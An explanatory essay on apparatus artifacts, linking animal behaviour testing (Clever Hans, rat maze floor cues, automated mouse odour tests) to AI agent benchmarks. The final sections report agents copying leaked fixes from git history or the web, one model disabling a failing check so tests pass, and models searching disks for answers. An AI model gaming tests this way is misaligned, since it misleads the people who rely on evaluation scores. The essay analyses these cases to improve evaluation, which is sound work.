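# Apparatus artifacts in automated behavioral testing and what they imply for AI evaluations

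## How animals and AI agents are tested by machine, and what an apparatus artifact is

In an automated behavioural test, a machine sets a task for a subject, records what the subject does and turns the record into a score. Neuroscientists have tested rats, mice and pigeons this way for decades, and AI developers now test language models by the same general method. In both fields the tester wants to measure a *construct*, which is an ability or tendency such as working memory or skill at programming. The tester can observe only behaviour, not the construct itself, and behaviour depends partly on the *apparatus*, which means everything in the test except the subject: equipment, procedure, surroundings, recording and scoring. An *apparatus artifact* is a result that the apparatus produces but the tester credits to the subject.

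### A mouse test from start to finish

*AutonoMouse* (Erskine, Bus and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that tests the sense of smell in mice with very little human help. Up to 25 mice share a home cage, each with an identity chip under its skin. Food is always available, but the mice have to work for water. A thirsty mouse climbs a ramp to a small chamber above the cage. It breaks an infrared beam as it enters, and a door closes behind it to keep the others out. A coil reads the chip, and the software looks up the animal's next trial.

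An odour then flows into the chamber. In each pair of odours, only one signals water. A sensor on the water spout detects licks, and the software divides the odour period into four equal parts and counts a response only if the mouse licks in at least three of them. A response to the rewarded odour brings a drop of water, while a response to the other brings none and lengthens the wait before the next trial from 4 seconds to between 8 and 12. The two odours swap roles for roughly half of the mice, so that a natural preference for one smell is not mistaken for learning.

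The score is the average of two rates:

score = ½ × (correct rewarded trials ÷ all rewarded trials + correct unrewarded trials ÷ all unrewarded trials)

A mouse that licks on every trial gets all the rewarded trials right and all the unrewarded trials wrong, so it scores 0.5, which is chance. The mice averaged 333 trials a day and took 54 to 398 trials to reach 80% correct on their first pair of odours.

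Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *Operant House*, give each mouse its own cage with a touchscreen. To test working memory, the software flickers a panel on the left or right, waits, and then lights both. A mouse that touches the panel that did not flicker gets two seconds of water. If it touches the other panel, the chamber light turns on for ten seconds. In some experiments, mice ate or slept during the wait, so they had to remember the flicker for longer than the programmed time, and the extra time differed between experimental groups. Otsuka and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without the overlong waits.

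### An agent test from start to finish

An *agent* is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. In Terminal-Bench, a widely used test, agents carry out technical jobs by typing commands into a computer's terminal. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task consists of a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off software environment with its own files and programs), test scripts, and a reference solution.

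The program that runs the test, called the *evaluation harness*, starts a fresh container for each task, puts the agent inside and records what happens. A language model on its own only produces text, so a second program, the *scaffold*, turns that text into action. Terminus 2, a scaffold released with the benchmark, prompts the model to reply in a fixed format with an analysis, a plan, the commands to run, and a statement of whether the task is complete. The scaffold runs the commands and sends the output back to the model, and this repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the time runs out. The harness then runs the test scripts. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each marked pass or fail, and the score is the share that pass (*HARBOR*, 2026). The same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so testers repeat the tasks. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) allowed five hours per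 trial and averaged three trials of each task.

Scaffold and evaluation harness are easy to confuse, partly because many papers call both "harness". The scaffold is the part of the agent that lets the model act, while the evaluation harness is the part of the test that sets the tasks, keeps the records and grades the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes this distinction. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, builds a similar division into its testing software, where a dataset supplies the questions, a "solver" (which can be an entire agent) answers them and a "scorer" grades the answers.

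Anthropic adds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. The scaffold is therefore part of the subject when a claim is about a finished product, but part of the apparatus when the claim is about the model alone. In the latter case, a tester can mistake the scaffold's quirks for the model's.

| Part of the test | Mouse | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The mouse | The model, or the model with its scaffold |
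| Surroundings | Chamber above the home cage | Container |
| Cue | Odour | Written instruction |
| Response | Licks at a spout | Commands, which the scaffold runs |
| Record | Lick sensor | Log of every step, and the final state of the container |
| Grading rule | Licks in three of four periods | Test scripts |
| Consequence | Water, or a longer wait | Usually none until the test is over |
| Score | Average of two success rates | Share of tasks passed |

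The two setups are least alike in the row on consequences, because the mouse has to work out the task from the water it receives, while the agent reads a description of it at the start.

### Clever Hans

Neither test has a person in the room, and the best-known reason for that precaution is the case of a horse named Hans. In 1904, Wilhelm von Osten was showing Hans to visitors in Berlin. The horse seemed to add, read and name musical tones, mostly by tapping out answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans* (1911), Oskar Pfungst reports how he worked out what the horse was doing.

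Pfungst showed Hans cards with numbers on them, alternating trials in which the questioner knew the number with trials in which nobody present did. Hans was right in 98% of trials when the questioner knew the number and 8% when nobody did. In trials with large blinders, Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. When von Osten asked a question, he leaned forward a little, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, von Osten's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Von Osten did not know he was making these movements. Pfungst then made them on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until 20, Hans tapped 20.

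A control is also a piece of apparatus, and it can fail. An earlier pair of blinders was too small, so in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peeked. He got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it seem that the horse needed no visual signal.

Beran (2012), in *Did you ever hear the one about the horse that could count?*, concludes from the case that a person who knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the response. Concern about the experimenter's influence partly inspired the Wisconsin General Test Apparatus and, later, the testing of primates by computer. The Wisconsin apparatus, standard equipment for testing monkeys, hides the experimenter from the animal, as does the closed Skinner box, now usually called an operant chamber.

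### What automation removes and what it adds

Human testers cause other problems besides unintended signals. *Automated Home-Cage Testing as a Tool to Improve Reproducibility of Behavioral Research?* (Richter, 2020) describes an analysis of a large archive of pain tests on mice, in which the experimenter's identity affected the results more than the animals' genes did. An automated cage removes that influence from the test itself, along with most of the handling and the disagreements between observers over how to count a behaviour. AI testers have related reasons to automate. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for the measurement and evaluation of advanced AI, cites scale and consistency as the attractions of automated evaluation.

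But the machine that replaces the person also gives off signals as it works. Valves click, air may flow a little differently through one channel than another, and traces of an odour can stay in the tubing. These signals may be easier to learn than a person's, because a valve makes much the same sound on every trial, whereas von Osten's movements varied. Automation also changes how the animals live. Operant House requires each mouse to live alone, and Richter suspects that mice find handling more stressful when it is rare. Richter also objects more generally that the more uniform the conditions are, the greater the risk of a finding that holds only under those conditions.

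Software tests can have artifacts like the clicking valve. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by looking through a project's version history, which contained work from earlier trials. A model may also be able to tell from such details that it is being tested.

### What counts as an apparatus artifact

An apparatus artifact is a result that the apparatus causes but that someone mistakes for a property of the animal or AI model being tested. Every apparatus affects behaviour, and this is not a problem as long as the tester knows about the effect.

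An apparatus artifact can make a subject look more capable than it is, as it did with Hans, or less capable. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. A researcher at the company then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so nobody could have reproduced them exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and used a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. We can't tell from the two scores how much each change contributed, but most of the original shortfall was plainly not due to a lack of ability in the model.

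Researchers expose an artifact by changing the suspect part of the apparatus, leaving the rest alone and checking whether the result changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* cites the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson for the underlying principle that explaining an action requires finding out what the animal would have done if its circumstances had differed in some specific way.

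Three other problems can look similar.

*Random error* shrinks as trials accumulate, but an artifact does not. Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to cues from questioners who knew the answers, so a thousand more questions from such people would only have strengthened the false conclusion. The distinction is less clear in software, because one fault can affect many trials. If ten runs fail because the computer lacks memory, the ten failures are evidence of a single problem with the computer.

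With a *poorly chosen construct*, the apparatus works as intended but the tester draws too broad a conclusion. Erskine and colleagues damaged the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first processes smell, to different degrees in different mice. Mice with fairly large injuries could still tell two simple odours apart, but even small injuries impaired recognition of odours the mice had already learned. A tester who took the simple task as a measure of smell in general would have wrongly concluded that the small injuries were harmless.

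*Memorised answers* are a problem specific to AI testing. If a model's training data included the test questions and their solutions, the model can answer from memory, and repairing the container or the grader won't prevent this. The tester needs new questions, whereas an answer left in the container only has to be removed.

### The mouse that listens to the valve

Suppose that a mouse in the odour task ignores the odours and licks whenever it hears one particular valve open. Is it failing the test, or passing a different one? (Erskine and colleagues switched valves from trial to trial to rule this out, so the case is hypothetical for their mice.)

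The mouse's score is no evidence, in either direction, about whether it can smell the difference. The result could be called a failure because the test was meant to find out whether the mouse has this ability, and the mouse has not shown it. But a failure would require trials in which only the odour could guide the mouse and it did badly, and there were none. It is more accurate to say that the mouse passed an unintended hearing test. Hans's case is different because Pfungst ran trials without the signal, and Hans failed them.

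Whether something is an artifact depends partly on the construct the tester meant to measure. A researcher who wanted to know how quickly mice learn any signal for water could use the listening mouse's score as it stands. The cause of the licking is a fact in either case, and the construct determines only whether that cause is a nuisance. The same is true of tests of AI agents. Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. That is a failure if the construct is following the policy, but arguably a success if it is helping the customer.

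### The four parts of a score

It helps to write a score as a sum:

score = subject effect + apparatus effect + interaction + random error

Y = S + A + I + E

S is the subject's average over all the apparatuses in a study. A is the amount by which one apparatus raises or lowers everybody's score. I, the interaction, is whatever that apparatus adds or takes away for this subject in particular, and E is chance variation from one run to the next. If two subjects take the test on the same apparatus, the difference between them is

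Y₁ − Y₂ = (S₁ − S₂) + (I₁ − I₂) + (E₁ − E₂)

In this comparison, S is the difference the tester is looking for. A cancels out as long as both subjects actually used the same apparatus, but I does not, and it can enlarge, hide or reverse the difference. E blurs the difference, and more trials reduce this blurring.

In a hypothetical test, two mice have an equally good sense of smell, but one is deaf. The tester runs both with clicking valves and again with silent ones, and chance does not affect the results.

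| | Clicking valves | Silent valves | Average (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing mouse | 95 | 75 | 85 |
| Deaf mouse | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The hearing mouse leads by 20 points with the clicking valves, 10 from the subject effect S and 10 from the interaction, but the lead disappears with the silent valves. S still differs by 10 points between the mice, even though their sense of smell is equally good, because S is an average over the equipment that the tester happened to use. If every laboratory had bought the clicking model, the interaction would be zero and the whole 20 points would be counted in S, and repeating the test on that model would never reveal the artifact.

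Agent tests have the same structure. *TerminalWorld* (2026) ran several scaffolds through one evaluation harness. Most of them had to be installed inside each container, and in some containers the installation failed. Terminus 2 needs no installation, so it avoided those failures. Its error rates were 3.5–5.5%, against 4.5–21.5% for the others. The containers were the same for every agent but affected some more than others, which makes this an interaction if the subject is the agent as a whole. If the test compares models, the scaffold becomes part of the apparatus. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found that on Terminal-Bench 2.0 the gaps between scaffolds were much larger than the standard errors of most of the scores, and that the choice of model also mattered. A better scaffold leaves the ranking of models unchanged if it raises every model's score by the same amount,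 but if it helps some models more than others, the ranking may depend on which scaffold the tester picked.

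## Unintended cues in animal tests

Clever Hans read his answers from a person's head movements, but an animal can also read them from the equipment. *Cue leakage* happens when the apparatus unintentionally gives the subject a signal that reveals the right response. The signal has to vary with the right answer, and the animal has to be able to sense it. Testers easily misjudge what an animal can sense because they inspect the equipment with their own eyes and ears. Genzel (2021) points out in *How to Control Behavioral Studies for Rodents* that rodents smell and hear things that people cannot, yet people tend to build rodent tasks around visual cues.

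One of her examples is the water maze, a pool in which a rat or mouse has to find a platform hidden under the surface. The tester wants to know whether the animal remembers where the platform is in relation to the room. Some animals head for a large landmark, such as a bunched-up curtain. Others swim in a circle at a fixed distance from the wall until they reach the platform. Both methods work, and neither requires the kind of memory the test is meant to measure.

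### Shepard's floor

In the early twentieth century, psychologists disagreed about which sense rats use to run a maze. *The Effect of Floor Cues upon the Mastery of the Unit-alike Maze* (Curtis, 1936), a University of Michigan doctoral thesis, recounts the dispute. John B. Watson blinded one group of rats, partly deafened another and removed the sense of smell from a third. All could still run the maze, so he concluded that rats steer mainly by *kinaesthesis*, the feeling of their own movements.

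This reasoning has a gap, because a rat that can use either of two signals will cope with the loss of either one, so removing them one at a time can make both look unnecessary. Watson did deprive one rat of sight, smell and whiskers together, but it could still hear. One of his results also fitted badly with his conclusion. When he put trained rats down in the middle of the maze, more than half set off correctly before turning a corner, although straight alleys feel much alike to a moving rat.

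In the 1920s John F. Shepard, a psychologist at Michigan, built a maze from a row of identical units. At each junction, one turn led onward and the other into a dead end. The correct turn was on the same side in every unit except one. A rat guided only by its own movements would have to keep some sort of count from the start to find that unit. After his rats had learned the maze, Shepard began putting them in at different points. They still turned the other way in the right unit, so they were recognising the unit itself.

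Shepard tried to find out which cue the rats were using. He raised the walls to block their view of the room, moved the whole maze and ran the rats in the dark. After a few hesitant runs in darkness, they did as well as before. He straightened the wall panels, bent them the other way, and finally took the maze apart, shuffled the panels and rebuilt it, all without effect. He tested for scent by wiping the alleys with water after each run and by turning the linoleum squares at the junctions 180 degrees, so that any trail would lead into the dead end, but the rats made no errors.

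Then he swapped the piece of alley floor just before the exceptional junction with the matching piece from the previous unit. All the rats seemed confused when they got there, and many made the exceptional turn one unit too early. The early turns are much better evidence than the confusion, because the turn had moved with the floor, whereas any change might upset a rat.

Shepard thought the rats were listening to their own footsteps, which might resonate differently from one part of the floor to another. The covering was uniform, and changes to the layers underneath disturbed the rats more than changes to the surface did. He tried rubberised cloth, felt, cotton batting, lead strips and pressed wood, but the rats eventually found a usable difference in every one.

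### Curtis and the sand

In a first study in 1931, Quin Curtis, who did his doctoral work with Shepard, laid sand an inch and a half deep, covered it with oilcloth and trained rats on a short version of the maze. When he started them from a new place, they ran their usual number of units and turned, regardless of where the food had been. Curtis concluded that he had built a maze with no cues from the surroundings.

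His 1936 thesis shows that this went too far. The rats had not *used* the floor, but perhaps only because a habit of movement was easier. So Curtis made the habit useless. He kept the exceptional unit in one place and started the rats two, three or four units from it, equally often and in a changing order. The layout makes it possible to work out what a rat could score without sensing any difference between units. A rat that turned at random would have to guess two, three or four junctions correctly:

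random score = ⅓ × (¼ + ⅛ + 1⁄16) ≈ 15%

A rat with a fixed habit, such as passing two units and then making the other turn, would choose correctly from one of the three starting points, or 33% of the time. A rat that consistently scored above 33% was sensing something in the maze.

| Floor | Runs without error |
|---|---|
| Smooth concrete | 87% |
| Rubber sheet over 1½ inches of sand | 82% |
| Bare sand, 1½ inches | 67% |
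| Bare sand, 3½ inches | 65% |
| Bare sand, 9 inches | 53% |
| Suspended wire mesh | 46% |

No floor brought the average down to 33%. The differences between floors are less exact than they look, partly because Curtis used different groups of rats on many of them. He also excluded a rat that ran by habit from the concrete average, which would otherwise be about 80%, but included such rats in the wire mesh average. The fairest comparison is between the two deeper beds of sand. He moved eight rats from the 3½-inch bed to the 9-inch bed, and all eight did worse there despite their extra practice.

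Moving the rubber sheet gave the clearest evidence of where the signal came from. Curtis took the maze down, slid the sheet one unit toward the start and rebuilt the walls. Before the move, the rats made the exceptional turn in the proper unit on about 34 of 42 runs. Afterwards, they made it there on 6 runs and one unit earlier on 33.

The results with sand were more puzzling. Stirring it disrupted the rats' performance at first, but the effect faded with repetition, until Curtis could rake and mix the whole 3½-inch bed without affecting them. The rats may have switched to signals from deeper down, or learned to rely on something other than the floor. Curtis thought the second explanation less likely, because rats that no longer needed the floor should have done equally well on every later floor, and they did not.

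Curtis did not establish that the signal was a sound, and he wrote that his results neither supported nor opposed Shepard's idea. Rats scored poorly on deep sand, which fit the idea because sand deadens vibration. But they did worst on a stretched wire screen, which he had thought might be rich in resonances. He suggested making the floor vibrate continuously to drown out any such signal, but left the experiment to others.

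### Feynman's "Mr Young"

Most people who know of this work know it from *Cargo Cult Science*, the physicist Richard Feynman's commencement address at Caltech (Feynman, 1974), which does not mention Michigan. Feynman described an experiment run in 1937 by "a man named Young". Young had a corridor with doors along both sides, and wanted rats to go to the third door along from wherever he let them in. Instead, they went to the door where the food had last been. He painted the doors alike, used chemicals to change the smell and covered the corridor, but the rats could still tell which door it was. He finally found that they recognized the place by the sound of the floor, so he put the corridor on sand. Feynman complained that later experimenters ignored this and kept running rats in the old way.

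For years, readers who looked for Young's paper failed to find it. The writer Gwern, in *Feynman’s Maze-Running Story*, traces the anecdote to Shepard and Curtis. Several parts of this account are documented. A 1935 textbook by Norman Maier and Theodore Schneirla describes the floor experiments, including the sand. Curtis worked for a time at Cornell, where Feynman later taught, and Feynman recalled lecturing at Michigan in the late 1940s. The inference that "Young" was Curtis is strong but unproven. Gwern is guessing about how Feynman heard of the work, and also in suggesting that Feynman confused Curtis's name with that of Paul Thomas Young, a better-known animal psychologist who trained at Cornell.

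Feynman's version is also neater than the thesis. Curtis's rats ran through alleys with junctions, not past rows of doors. Sand reduced their success but didn't fool them completely, and nobody had proved they were using sound.

*Feynman's Maze-Running Story* confirms that hardly anyone cited Shepard's work but puts much of the blame on Shepard himself, who published a one-page abstract in 1929 and then almost nothing. When he submitted a full account in 1959, the journal's editor rejected it, believing that psychologists had long known about floor cues.

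### Paint and other smells

A story about smell has weaker support and is best treated as a reported anecdote. Rats in Nicholas Rawlins's laboratory at Oxford seemed to find their way through a maze by slight differences in the colour of its walls, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. It turned out that they were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats could no longer tell the colours apart. The story appears in a 2020 paper on machine learning by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, which *Feynman’s Maze-Running Story* quotes. Their source is a conversation one of them had with Rawlins in the early 1990s, which Rawlins confirmed by email in 2019. The paper cites no published experiment, so nobody can check how many rats took part or how the experimenters removed the smell.

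*Discriminative odor cues in the runway* examines another smell leak directly. Rats ran down a straight alley that held food on two trials, none on the next two, and so on. According to earlier work, rats cannot follow this pattern from memory. But every rat got the same outcome on a given trial, so traces left by the first rats could show the later ones whether to expect food. The suggested remedy was an exhaust fan beneath the goal box that drew air through the whole alley. In *When a Rat Thinks He Smells a Rat He Lets the Experimenter*, Fanning (1980) also had rats that came to follow a double-alternation pattern. He then moved the last rat to the front of the running order each day, so that no other rat had run just before it.

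### Controls in two automated tests

In AutonoMouse, the automated odour test, Erskine and colleagues began guarding during training against valves that could reveal which odour was being released. They supplied each odour through more than one valve and changed the combination from trial to trial. One trial might use 20 millilitres a minute from the first valve and 80 from the second, and another might use different proportions or valves. The total stayed at 100 millilitres a minute, so the odour was constant while the clicks, the airflow and any contamination varied.

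Once the mice were performing above chance, Erskine and colleagues introduced valves that had never carried that odour for those animals. With the first pair of odours, nine mice averaged 0.83 over the 12 trials before the change and 0.77 over the 12 trials after it, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.52). The researchers also moved the odour bottles to different positions, in case the mice had learned to recognise an impurity in a particular channel, and the average went from 0.79 to 0.78. When they diverted the odour into the exhaust, so that trials continued but no odour reached the mouse, performance dropped to chance.

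The second test produced more cues that had to be hidden from the animal. In *Striatum supports fast learning but not memory recall*, Reinhold, Iadarola and colleagues (2025) held a mouse's head still while a motor moved a food pellet in front of it. About a fifth of a second after the pellet arrived, a pulse of light activated neurons in the mouse's visual cortex that the researchers had made sensitive to light. The mouse was supposed to learn that this activation meant food. But the motor makes a noise and the pellet has a smell, and both come before the pulse.

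To cover the motor's noise, Reinhold and colleagues played a loud recording of it throughout the session. They also ran the mechanism without a pellet 70% of the time, so a mouse that reached whenever it heard movement would usually find nothing. Fresh pellets just out of reach masked the smell of the real one, and a computer fan blew air toward the mouse's nose to keep it from smelling the approaching pellet. The box was completely dark. The researchers also trimmed some mice's whiskers, but this made no difference, so they did not do it to the rest.

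They then tested whether the mice were using the pulse. Trained mice reached when the pulse came without a pellet, but reached no more often than chance when a pellet came without the pulse. Placing a small piece of clay between the light and the skull eliminated the response.

The timing of the reaches gave Reinhold and colleagues another check, because mice that could detect the pellet never waited for the pulse. The score was built to count this against them:

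d′ = z(H) − z(F)

In the formula d′ = z(H) − z(F), H is the probability of at least one reach in the 0.4 seconds after the pulse, F is the same probability for a period before the pulse, and z converts each probability to a position on the normal curve. Suppose a mouse reaches after 40% of pulses and before 10% of them, which gives a d′ of about 1.0. If the mouse starts to smell the pellet and reaches before 30% of pulses, d′ falls to about 0.3, even though the mouse still reaches after 40% of them.

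Reinhold and colleagues report that some mice could still consistently detect the approaching pellet. They discarded sessions in which mice failed the checks, fewer than 15% of the total. This removes sessions in which mice obviously reached early, but it would miss a mouse that noticed the pellet only occasionally.

### Four kinds of control

These experiments used four kinds of control, and each supports a different conclusion.

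**Masking the cue** means hiding a suspected signal behind stronger stimulation of the same kind, as with the recorded motor noise and the spare pellets, or blocking it, as with the dark box. If the animal still succeeds when the mask is effective, it does not need that signal. But it is hard to know whether a mask is effective. A recording that hides the motor noise from human ears may leave out frequencies that a mouse can hear. A drop in performance is also ambiguous, because loud noise may disturb an animal that was never listening to the motor. Finally, a tester can only mask a signal that somebody has thought of.

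Scrambling a cue stops it from predicting the right answer, even if the animal can still sense it. Changing the valves from trial to trial scrambled clicks, airflow and contamination together, so Erskine and colleagues did not need to know which of them a mouse might use. However, scrambling protects only against features that vary, so a quirk shared by every route for the rewarded odour would remain.

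A tester can also move a cue so that it points to the wrong answer, as Shepard did with the floor pieces and Curtis with the rubber sheet. If the animal follows the moved cue, the tester has positive evidence that the animal was using it, which the other controls rarely provide. If the animal does not follow it, the cue may still matter, since an animal with several cues can fall back on another.

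If an animal has learned the peculiarities of one valve, replacing the valve should lower its score. A steady score is evidence that the animal did not depend on the old part, provided the new part does not have the same fault. The tester has to check the score before the animal learns the new part's peculiarities. Shepard's rats eventually learned to use every floor he gave them. The 12 trials in AutonoMouse were a sensible choice in this respect, because the mice had needed at least 54 to learn their first pair of odours.

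The tester can **remove the intended signal** and leave everything else running. If the animal keeps succeeding, there is a leak, even if nobody yet knows where. Curtis did this by varying the starting point, which made the rats' movements useless as a guide, and the rats still beat 33%. If performance falls to chance, as it did when the mice got no odour, the remaining signals are not enough by themselves. This is the only one of the four controls that can detect leaks the tester has not thought of.

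An animal may normally combine the intended signal with others, and Curtis found evidence that his rats did. When he added some runs that started only one unit from the exceptional turn, the rats began to turn too early on their ordinary runs, where correct turns fell from 306 to 277 out of 420. They had been using the maze's local cues together with a rough sense of how far they had come.

An unintended cue can also be part of the intended signal, so removing one removes both. Some odours stimulate both the sense of smell and the trigeminal nerve, which carries touch and irritation from the face. Erskine and colleagues therefore included odours that act on smell alone. Mice with large injuries to the olfactory bulb eventually did about as well as uninjured mice on an ordinary pair of odours, but clearly worse on a pair that did not stimulate the nerve. The injured mice may have been partly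 feeling the ordinary odours. Diverting the air could not have revealed this, because it removes the smell and the irritation together.

### How little nine mice can rule out

Erskine and colleagues conclude from the valve and bottle tests that the mice were learning only the odour. A p-value of 0.52 is weak support for that. It means that if the new valves made no difference, about half of such experiments would still show a gap at least as large as the observed one, not that the valves had a 52% chance of being harmless.

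A confidence interval, which gives the range of true changes reasonably compatible with the data, is more useful here. For the first pair of odours, the standard deviations were 0.16 before the change and 0.22 after it, so

standard error = √((0.16² + 0.22²) ÷ 9) ≈ 0.09

95% interval = −0.06 ± 2.12 × 0.09, or roughly −0.25 to +0.13

Erskine and colleagues describe the test as paired, meaning that it compares each mouse with itself, but their 16 degrees of freedom belong to a comparison of two separate groups of nine, and the calculation above follows that. Their other published figures give these intervals:

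| Change | Before | After | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New valves, first odour pair | 0.83 | 0.77 | −0.06 (−0.25 to +0.13) |
| New valves, new odour pair | 0.85 | 0.89 | +0.04 (−0.11 to +0.19) |
| New valves, familiar odour pair | 0.97 | 0.92 | −0.05 (−0.12 to +0.02) |
| Bottles moved | 0.79 | 0.78 | −0.01 (−0.13 to +0.11) |

With the old valves, the mice scored 33 points above the chance level of 50 on the first pair. If they had relied entirely on those valves, they should have lost all 33 points when the valves were changed. The interval excludes a loss that large, but not a loss of 25 points, about three quarters of what they had learned. The other three comparisons make such heavy reliance on the valves less plausible, but each is still compatible with a loss of more than 10 points.

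With mice this variable, narrowing the first interval to ±5 points would take about 115 animals. Running more trials per mouse would be easier, but it would also give the mice time to learn the new valves. A true paired analysis might narrow the interval without more animals or trials, because it removes lasting differences between mice.

Nine mice were enough for the test without odour because a mouse that relies on the odour should fall to chance, and a drop that large is easy to detect. The mice averaged slightly below chance, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.38). This result doesn't rule out a weak unintended cue, but one strong enough to explain scores above 80% is unlikely.

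## Answers that leak to AI agents through the test environment

In an animal test, a leaked cue usually shows only which of a few responses is right. An AI agent can find the complete answer, because the test environment may contain a copy or let the agent download one. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the term *solution contamination* for cases where an agent solves a task with information that the tester did not intend it to have and that it would lack in the real situation the test imitates. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, agents found a solution that somebody had accidentally left in a configuration file.

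Memorised training data is a separate problem from a leaky environment, which can give the answer even to a model whose training ended before the task existed. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) measured memorisation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, by showing each model a task's identifier and a few pieces of the bug report, but none of the code. Every model showed clear signs of memorisation on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled details of the actual fix or the tests on more than 18%.

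A faulty grader is a different problem from a leaked answer. When an agent copies a leaked fix, the grader correctly accepts it because the fix works. But CAISI also found that OpenAI's o4-mini had disabled a failing check instead of fixing the bug behind it, and the tests still passed.

*Reward hacking* means scoring well without doing the intended task. Copying a leaked fix and switching off a check can both count as reward hacking, but leaks and reward hacking can also occur separately. An agent may find a later version of the code while reading a project's history for ordinary reasons, or it may search for a fix that is not there. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 programming tasks in containers with no network access and no trace of the fixes. Nearly all of the models searched for the fixes anyway, and some searched the entire disk. Gui thinks they learned the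 habit in training environments that did leak. If so, they brought the habit to the test, unlike a mouse that learns to use a valve's click from the water it earns during the test.

### Why publicly fixed bugs leak

SWE-bench and the benchmarks based on it give an agent a bug report and a copy of a program's code from just before developers fixed the bug. The agent edits the code, and hidden tests check whether the edit works. Creating realistic tasks this way takes little effort because the original developers have already written both the fix and the tests. But it also makes the fix available publicly, usually on GitHub, and often in the agent's own copy of the project.

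The copy leaks because Git, the program that records a project's history, keeps a snapshot of each saved version, called a *commit*. A tester who downloads a project and winds it back to an old commit changes the version on display, but the later commits stay on the disk. Deleting the labels that point to them hides them from ordinary listings without erasing them. They remain until Git's clean-up routine runs, and by default even that keeps recent material. An agent can list the hidden commits with a single command.

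*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case in which an agent looked up the answer. The task was to fix a security fault in bluemonday, a program that strips dangerous code out of web pages. Before editing anything, the agent looked for the original fix by searching the project's history for an issue number. It opened a commit and followed its changes almost line for line, and the resulting patch passed the tests. In their normal setup, the researchers delete the history and start a new one containing only the faulty version.

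Copies of the answer can also survive outside the version history. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports one case in which a model took the missing code from a folder of build products and another in which the code came from a parallel source directory. An agent with internet access can also download a newer release of the program. CAISI saw OpenAI's o3 do this with an ordinary package installer and then read the corrected source.

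Tests outside programming have the same weakness. GPT-5 solved some Cybench puzzles by downloading walkthroughs that former competitors had posted. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that reveal the name of a benchmark from pages that give both the question and the answer. Testers can block known sites, but Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, points out that a blocklist needs constant upkeep.

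### Cursor's audit

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, reports a 2026 audit by Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool. Cursor had a language model read the records of 731 runs by Anthropic's Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro. The auditing model judged whether the agent had retrieved the known answer in each run. It saw the bug report and everything the agent did, but not whether the run had passed.

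In 57% of the runs, the agent found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's history. The auditor judged that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the runs that passed. One agent found a copy of the benchmark online that included the hidden tests and the official solution.

Cursor then reran the tests in a closed setup. It replaced each project's history with a single commit and blocked internet access, except to a list of sites where programs download the packages they need.

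| Test | Model | Open | Closed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.6 | not given | not given | under 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

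Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of the tasks and had looked up the answer in 63% of those passes, which is about 55% of all tasks. If it had been unable to solve any of those without looking, its score should have fallen by about 55 points. It fell by 14.1, so Opus could apparently solve most of the tasks whose answers it had looked up. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. A leading model had copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed, and it still passed 237 of them with the site blocked.

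The 63% also depends on the auditor's judgement, which Jain does not report checking against human readers. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of three models for a similar audit, and people agreed with the panel 82.3% of the time on whether an attempt to exploit a leak had succeeded. The drops in score are firmer evidence because they do not depend on an auditor.

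Cursor has a stake in the findings. It makes Composer 2.5, and Jain uses the results to argue for tests built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But the audit was unflattering to Cursor, since Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro of any model in the study.

### Academic and other industry studies

In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) removed less than Cursor did, deleting only the commits made after each task's starting point and keeping the code and earlier history. On SWE-bench Pro, with five runs per task, Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.45% to 50.58% and GPT-5.4's from 59.90% to 56.58%. Scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro and several other models barely changed.

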